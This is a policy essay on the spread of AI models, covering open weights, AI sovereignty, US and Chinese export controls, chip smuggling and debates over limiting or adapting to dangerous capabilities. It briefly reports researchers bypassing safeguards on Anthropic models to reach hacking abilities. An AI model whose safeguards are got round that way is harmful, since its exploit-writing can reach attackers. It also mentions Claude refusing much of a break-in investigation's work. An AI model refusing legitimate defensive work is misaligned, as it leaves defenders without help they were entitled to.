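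Open models look better for poor countries than expensive closed models, but they are unlikely to close the gap with rich countries by themselves, because countries that already have reliable electricity, good internet connections and trained workers can gain the most from them.

### Depending on another country's AI

A country that rents AI from abroad saves the cost of building it, but the supplier can withdraw it. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 led to complaints abroad that Washington held a "kill switch". Segal suggests that AI firms could also cut off weaker states without a government order, in disputes over taxes or online content rules.

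Many governments now want what they call AI sovereignty, or more control over the AI their countries use, but few expect to make everything at home. The Stanford memo suggests "AI agency" as a better name, because most governments want several suppliers and some domestic capacity in case a supplier cuts them off. It finds a large gap between governments' plans and their ability to carry them out, since many projects lack clear funding or technical staff.

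Open weights reduce the dependence, but how far depends on where a country runs them.

| Arrangement | Who could stop the service at once | What the country still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer or its government | Everything |
| Open-weight model on rented foreign servers | The server company or its government | Chips and newer models |
| Open-weight model on the country's own servers | No foreign supplier | Replacement chips and newer models |
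| Domestic model on the country's own servers | No foreign supplier | Replacement chips |

CFG warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models without much thought exchange one dependency for another. This is partly right, because a European hospital with its own copy of Kimi K3 relies on the developer, Moonshot, for improvements and may not be able to tell whether Moonshot built in hidden faults. But Moonshot can't turn that copy off, so the hospital is much safer than a customer of a closed model.

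Dependence on foreign chips lasts longer than dependence on foreign models, because a country needs advanced chips whatever model it runs, and almost no country can make them. But losing access to chips does harm more slowly. A supplier can shut off an API within hours, whereas a country that could no longer buy chips would probably still have more than half of its old ones after five years. The loss would hurt most where AI use was growing quickly, since the country could not add capacity.

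The EU has more means than most to reduce its dependence. It operates 19 "AI Factories", which give companies and researchers access to computing, and hopes to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. CFG also proposes using public procurement. European public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so shifting even 1 percent to European AI developers would provide €20 billion, about a fifth of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Public services would get worse wherever the European product was inferior, so CFG opposes a general requirement to buy open models. Money would also not quickly solve Europe's shortage of advanced AI engineers, for whom CFG counts fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy.

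Smaller countries can try to protect their access to AI by making a cut-off harmful to the supplier. The Stanford memo gives Brazil's energy and India's data as examples of what the United States might want in return for reliable access to its best models. Chile or Indonesia might use minerals in the same way. A threat to withhold such resources loses force once a country carries it out, because the other side looks for other sources. Countries with nothing scarce to offer have little to bargain with. The memo also reports that many governments doubt American promises.

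Middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources but far fewer than the United States or China, could also pool their purchases and support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware. They would first have to agree on common standards, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. The United States might also offer some of them separate deals to keep the group from forming.

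How much all this matters depends on the gap between open and closed models. If open models stay about six months behind, most hospitals, schools and tax offices can manage with what the Stanford memo calls "good enough" AI. Governments would then need the best closed models only for a few tasks, such as defending against the newest cyberattacks. But if AI begins to improve itself and the leading companies pull away, countries without access to their models could fall behind even if they had trained their engineers well. Segal thinks that middle powers might then never catch up. In that case, leading-sector theory would be right about AI, even if Ding is right about steam, machine tools and computers.

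## Export controls on chips and models

Model weights and research papers cost almost nothing to copy, but chips have to be manufactured, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML sells. A government with influence over these companies can therefore limit a distant rival's computing power.

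The United States has tried to restrict exports of advanced chips since 2022. Its rules cover many products made abroad with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives 4,800 as the TPP at which a data-centre chip is controlled whatever its other features.

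### American rules before November 2026

US rules introduced in October 2022 required licences to sell the most advanced chips to China. The rules partly depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to a measure based on a chip's performance relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to catch shipments that reached China indirectly, and restricted more chip-making equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules.

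In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world's countries into three groups. As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* describes them, the United States and 18 allies would have had full access to chips, more than 100 other countries would have faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips each, and China and Russia would have received none. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Nvidia argued that such limits would drive friendly countries to buy from China's Huawei. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

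The administration then relaxed some of the limits on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026), the US government takes 25 percent of these sales. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

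### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. The October 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't say whether this covered chips that stayed in a country such as Malaysia and did calculations for a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips then rose in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centres to serve China.

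A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

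Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The supplier needs a licence. If the centre first serves only Norwegian customers and brings in the Chinese developer a year later, the centre itself needs permission for the change. According to WilmerHale, if the centre won't tell the supplier who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation.

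The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. BIS can add more countries. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports, but not from the restriction on serving Chinese customers. The main exemption from that restriction is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those on shopping sites.

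Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the main sanction available against foreign operators that already have their chips, and it works best on those that want to buy more.

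The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, but it has not become law. BIS now says some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule.

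### What 750 chips can do

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so about 750 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. This limit is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a buyer in most countries import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

Chips rarely run at full speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of their maximum, 750 H100s do about

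750 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17

operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, a size that several governments have used to identify the most powerful models, would take about 3.4 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.7 years. With 8-bit operations, which the H100 does twice as fast, it would still take more than five years. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a model of that size on rented chips without a licence.

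Smaller training runs are feasible on 750 chips. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which would take about five months on that many chips. Adapting a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on twelve H200s, so 750 H200s could run about 60 copies.

A Chinese company might also rent just under 750 chips at each of ten data centres. It could not combine them to train one model, because the rule counts centres that share a workload as a single centre. But each centre could run its own copies of K3, since the copies don't need to communicate. The rule therefore limits training much better than it limits use.

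Like any fixed limit on compute, the threshold will weaken as training methods improve. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, then two years from now, three and a half months on 750 chips could be roughly enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Many controlled chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The middle estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China, with the rest coming from legal imports and China's own factories.

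The low end of the range is fairly well supported, since indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. The rest is an estimate of undetected diversion. Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

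Prosecutions show how chip smuggling works. In one case, smugglers allegedly took H100s and H200s to American warehouses, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and shipped them abroad (Savov, *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*). The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty. By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, a small number for a trade that is probably worth billions of dollars.

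The largest case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a list of customers it would not sell to. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts a New York Times finding that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months afterwards. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

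The case also raises doubts about enforcement. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called the official in charge of BIS about the investigation. Within weeks, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, BIS staff had to clear any request to Nvidia with that official. It is unclear whether the call led to the restriction, and BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The remote-access rule appeared days later.

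Renting chips abroad may matter as much as smuggling them. Financial Express cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. At roughly 36,000 TPP (total processing performance) or more per chip, their combined performance is over 100 times the new threshold.

The research group UnemploymentLabs has found evidence in the weights of Chinese models that Blackwell chips were used to make them. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores share the work. Nvidia's older Hopper chips use 132 cores, while Blackwell chips use 148 or 152. Traces of the pattern survive training, so the researchers could test which number of cores reproduced it. Their method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Six Chinese models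 released since April 2026, including K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched Blackwell.

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) stresses that the traces don't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. They identify the hardware that set each model's initial parameter values, which probably also did the training. Moonshot could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad, and renting them abroad was apparently legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The researchers estimate that K3 needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, far above the new rule's threshold of about 330. The rule could obstruct K3's successor if Moonshot rented the chips abroad, but it would have no effect on chips in China.

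### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The case that controls work rests mainly on China's difficulty in making its own chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that restrictions on equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre level. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, those chips would provide only about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. CFR expects the share to fall to 2 percent by 2027, even if Huawei's production grows fivefold.

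These percentages suggest that China can't easily replace the chips it is denied, although they compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, which China doesn't need to match to train a leading model. The use of Blackwell chips also suggests this, since Chinese developers would hardly take such trouble to get them if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. The largest Chinese models have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the 10^26 mark.

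Critics can point out that the best Chinese open models have stayed within about six months of the frontier despite the controls. If the controls were meant to keep China from building strong models, they have failed. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to use less compute and the Chinese government a reason to support Huawei. Nvidia's warning about lost customers is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in selling more chips.

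Both sides may be describing the same modest delay. Suppose that stopping all smuggling would have left a Chinese developer with a third less compute. If training methods improve sixfold a year, it would have reached the same capability

ln(1.5) / ln(6) ≈ 0.23

years later, or almost three months. With a tenth of the compute, the delay would have been about 15 months. This counts only training, and a developer with fewer chips would also run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Leaky controls can therefore cost a rival a few months, and much tighter ones could cost it a year or more. No one can observe how good Chinese models would have been without controls, so the short lag doesn't prove that controls had no effect.

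### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves in June 2026. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use their full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a general rule.

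Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented. BIS had also said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

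The government began to make exceptions on 26 June, when it sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

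The case shows that a government can recall a closed model, at least for a while. But the recall depended on a company within the government's reach and willing to comply. It also interrupted the work of defenders and ordinary American customers, which made it hard to sustain. Anyone who had stolen the weights in May could have kept using them during the recall.

### The legal status of published weights

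American export rules generally don't cover information that its owner has made public, so they don't cover the weights of a model that anyone may download. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have changed this, since it dealt only with closed weights, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on those. Before a developer published a model, Commerce could still send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, though the developer could challenge the letter in court.

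Once a model's weights are public, a change in the law would have little effect on existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint for a model as large as K3, but a model that runs on a phone can realistically be controlled only before release.

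### China's draft controls

While the United States has mostly tried to limit what China can buy, China's draft of 16 October 2026 would limit what Chinese companies can sell or give away. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. The banned AI technologies include programs that write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or central government.

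Other large models would need a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) reads the draft as covering any model that meets one of three tests.

| Test | Released Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 operations in training | None |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models |
| In the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or another such measure | Depends on the ranking |

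The parameter test is better suited than the test based on operations to Chinese models such as K3. These models use few of their weights for each token, which keeps training compute low, so the operations test would miss them. Developers could avoid the parameter test by building a model slightly under 2 trillion parameters, but the top-ten test might still catch a good one. Bloomberg reports in The Straits Times that the restrictions apply to models trained on "important data" that also meet a test of size or ranking, which would cover fewer models than ChinaTalk's account suggests.

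The licence requirement would cover a model's weights, source code, and unpublished designs and training methods. The draft exempts published technology, so it doesn't try to recall K3. Future open-source releases could receive automatic licences, but the government could later stop issuing them. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, after the draft appeared, so the proposal evidently didn't stop open releases immediately.

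The draft treats online access much more leniently than the American order did, and its rules get stricter as the weights come closer to leaving the developer's control. For example, a European bank could use an unpublished Chinese model above the threshold through a website or API without a licence. If the developer ran the model in its own data centre in Europe, that would count as an export but could qualify for automatic approval. If the developer installed the model on the bank's servers, the developer would need an ordinary licence.

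The draft is also meant to keep know-how in China when companies change hands. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence, but engineers who moved to jobs abroad would still take their knowledge with them.

The catalogue changes were still a proposal on 29 October, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), and the ministries accepted comments until 15 November. But one part took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk thinks the government wants the data before deciding what to license. The registration form also covers exports made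 without a contract, which may help the government find out about open releases.

### What each rule can stop

The American chip rules and China's draft hardly overlap, and the June order did something neither does. The table assumes that companies comply and China adopts its draft unchanged.

| | US chip rules, including remote access | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing directly, but they limit the chips available to run large models | Transfers of two closed models' weights to foreigners | New transfers of the largest models' weights, but not those already published |
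| Know-how | Transfers of chip technology, but not of AI training methods | Very little | Transfers of unpublished code, training methods and chip designs, but not what engineers remember |
| Chips | Legal sales and large-scale rental, but only some smuggling | Nothing | Nothing, since finished chips are not covered |
| Access to a hosted model | Nothing directly, though a provider short of chips can serve fewer customers | All foreign use of the two models, for as long as the order lasts | Nothing, since websites, apps and APIs are exempt |

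## Limiting the spread or adapting to it

Export rules cannot undo the spread of Kimi K3, but the 2026 rules may delay its successors or make them harder to run. People who accept that containment is only partial disagree about what to do. Some want tighter limits, at least on the most dangerous capabilities. Others would rather prepare hospitals, power companies and laboratories for attackers who have much the same models as everyone else.

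Toner accepts the premises of the usual case for limits but not its conclusion. The case is that AI is improving at programming and science, which could make hugely destructive attacks easier. Enough people would attempt them, the argument goes, society can't reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions, so governments must prevent wide access to such models.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

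Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Their restrictions are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. They think keeping model weights from a superpower's spies would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

Their case assumes that AI removes a real obstacle to mass killing. They note that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The tests measure knowledge rather than laboratory work, so their scores can't settle the disagreement.

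Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that attackers gain more than defenders. Power and water companies may run software for years without installing fixes, because the systems can't stop running or the supplier has gone out of business, and many biological viruses still have no cure. Kapoor and Narayanan respond by pointing to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a core tool of defence. This is a good argument for browsers, whose makers have the staff to use such tools, but a weaker one for water plants. Hendrycks and colleagues already grant that frequently updated software such as Chrome is more resilient.

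One proposal for enforcing the limits is for governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down after crossing a forbidden border. The justification is a correlation of more than 95 percent between a model's training compute and its test scores. But the compute needed for any given ability falls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the police have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

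The plan also needs rival powers to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. China has less reason to help police chips that Washington refuses to sell it. An agreement on a single capability looks more realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one that would ban publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. At first, only the few developers near the frontier would have to comply.

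### Halting development, or watching everyone

A halt to frontier development would go further. MIRI's 2025 draft international agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some AI research. The research restrictions are meant to keep better methods from making the cap less effective, but they are the hardest part to enforce because inspectors can't track ideas the way they track chips.

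MIRI's case rests on the belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. A government that agreed would see nothing to gain from building it first. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would hold back, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt. They also think a treaty would be ineffective without means of verification. Verification is less of a problem for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

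The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general argument for limits in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a hypothetical nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. The discovery could not be undone, some people would want to use the bomb, and neither the police nor international institutions can reliably stop them. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation that discovered such a technology would almost certainly suffer devastation unless it became much better at policing and cooperation.

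The police would have to stop nearly every attack. If a million people have a destructive capability and one in a million tries to use it each year, police who stop 99 percent of attempts would let through one attack a century. If 100 million people have it, the same police would let through one a year. Bostrom therefore imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI screening the recordings for signs of an attack. He offered this to illustrate what safety might require and acknowledged that it could be abused.

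Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would by default destroy civilization, or whether people could invent a defence soon after its discovery. Total surveillance intended to prevent such a disaster might itself be irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance could support an unshakable totalitarian regime, which would also be a permanent disaster.

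### Preparing for wider access

Toner proposes instead using the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Companies and governments can lengthen it by delaying open releases, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that work on defences starts sooner. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of providing such help.

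A framework for choosing defences comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes them as given and acts later, in three ways:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, for example through agreements that help countries prosecute hackers abroad.
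- Defence makes an attempt more likely to fail, for example by using AI to detect intruders on a power company's network.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, for example with backup power and rapid repair plans.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to limiting the spread on grounds of liberty. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Keeping capable models scarce would probably require more and more of all three, because each cheaper model would need new restrictions. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They also call nonproliferation brittle,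 since one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

Each part of this case has its own difficulty. Toner admits that a buffer can vanish if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some adaptation also restricts innocent people, since laboratories that order DNA have to submit to screening. The most serious problem is that governments may not do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience, the policy they prefer, needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of this. They think this is why restrictions look attractive, since the president can act alone to impose them on a few companies.

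### Six months to prepare for a hacking tool

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into the control systems of power stations and hospitals, and open-weight models match it six months later, which is roughly how far they have lagged recently. Suppose also that the developer gives defenders access to the closed model on the first day. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Defence | Finished in six months? |
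|---|---|
| Search major browsers and operating systems for flaws and send out fixes | Mostly |
| Warn power, water and hospital operators and share signs of an attack | Yes |
| Make offline backups and rehearse a recovery | Only where organisations have staff to spare |
| Check smaller programs that volunteers maintain | Partly |
| Replace equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes | No |
| Train security staff for schools, clinics and small towns | No |

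A simple calculation shows how much a longer delay would help. Assume that a tenth of vulnerable systems can't be fixed without new equipment, which takes years. Among the rest, operators fix half of the remaining systems every two months. The share still exposed after m months of work is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(m/2)

| Months until attackers have the tool | Exposed if defenders start at once | Exposed if they start three months late |
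|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% |
| 6 | 21% | 42% |
| 12 | 11% | 14% |
| 24 | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the delay from six months to a year roughly halves the exposure. A second year reduces it by almost nothing more unless somebody replaces the old equipment. Wasting the first three months has the same effect as shortening the delay by three months, and if nobody works on defences, even a long delay leaves every system exposed. This favours a short delay followed by intense work on defences.

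### The same six months in biology

Now suppose the closed model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Defenders can finish much less before open models catch up.

| Defence | Finished in six months? |
|---|---|
| Tighten checks at DNA suppliers that already screen orders | Yes |
| Have trusted experts test whether the model helps people evade those checks | Yes |
| Stockpile masks and other protective equipment | Partly |
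| Get every supplier in the world to screen | No |
| Build a wide network for detecting outbreaks | No |
| Develop a universal flu vaccine or drugs that work against many viruses | No |

Vaccine makers can't design a vaccine for an unknown virus in advance. The United States authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That effort had enormous government support, and vaccinating the public took much longer. Dario Amodei cites it in his July 2026 post for Anthropic and says biological defence would take several years even in the best case.

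If the defences take five years and the lag is six months, the world is exposed for four and a half years. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 percent a year, the risk over that period is about 8.7 percent. Another year of delay, or starting the defences a year earlier, reduces it to about 6.8 percent. Extra delay stays valuable for much longer than in the hacking example, so the case for limits is stronger.

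Limits on the spread of AI can be narrow. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered information about biological threats out of training data, suggests that developers might be able to release a model openly while withholding its ability to help create such threats.

### The nuclear analogy

Supporters of limits often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. How far these lessons apply depends on four comparisons.

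| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material to track | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Chips, which inspectors can count, but also weights and methods, which people can copy |
| Holders | Nine states | Governments, companies and anyone able to run a downloaded model |
| Civilian value | Mainly power, medicine and research | Uses in almost every industry |
| Verification | Inspectors measure material, and sensors detect test explosions | Inspectors could examine large data centres, but a small server is easy to hide |

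The most direct attack on the nuclear analogy in 2025 was AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. It argues that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which needs an input that outsiders can't get elsewhere, and that chips fit this requirement poorly because of smuggling, Chinese competition and better training methods. It also argues that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI grows gradually with its performance. This is true of AI in general, but some dangerous abilities are closer to all or nothing. For example, a model that can help a novice make a working virus is far more dangerous than one that can only get the novice halfway.

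In September 2026 the nuclear policy researchers Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda argued in *Foreign Affairs* that people also exaggerate the success of nuclear controls. According to the Russian version in Minval, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure, while the cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite the controls.

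This history can also encourage supporters of limits. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to make nuclear weapons had done so. Asterisk traces such pessimism to the assumption that the barriers were technological rather than political. Many countries later became able to make the weapons and chose not to. Persuasion might also work on the few governments that can host frontier training, but nobody can negotiate with millions of people who each have a copy of a model.

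A former American nuclear war planner defends the analogy in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). He concedes that AI has no equivalent of plutonium and that open weights spread, but argues that treaties can cover things states can observe, such as very large computing clusters and military deployments. He says treaties could also bar AI from certain missions, such as authorising a strategic attack. This answers the objection for agreements among states but does little to stop a terrorist from using AI on a laptop.

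War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* draws another useful parallel, between the power of an American president and that of the heads of a few AI companies. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and each of these company heads can decide alone to release a model that others may use to harm millions. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person to approve the first use of nuclear weapons, and a similar rule could cover the release of dangerous models.

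Nuclear experience may help most with verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of verification that AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA checks civilian activity inside a country, which resembles monitoring how a company uses its chips. In arms control, states check one another's promises, sometimes through intrusive inspections and sometimes with distant sensors. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles have been political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in the test-ban talks of early 1963, Washington and Moscow disagreed only on the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. A later article in AI Frontiers similarly argues that the United States and China could verify an AI slowdown without futuristic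 technology, by giving auditors full access to the major companies.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The argument became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distillation. On 24 July companies replied with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that there were 235 by 2 August and that OpenAI had joined.

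The signatories admit that developers lose control of released weights, but they argue that defenders need comparable models and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports their argument by citing the Hugging Face break-in, whose investigators turned to an open model after Claude refused much of the work. The case is good evidence that defenders need models that will help them, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs the same models, since Anthropic could have given verified investigators a less restricted version of Claude.

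Anthropic didn't sign. In his post, Amodei denies ever seeking a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists, because the ban would restrict legitimate businesses and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to them because it also fears biological attacks.

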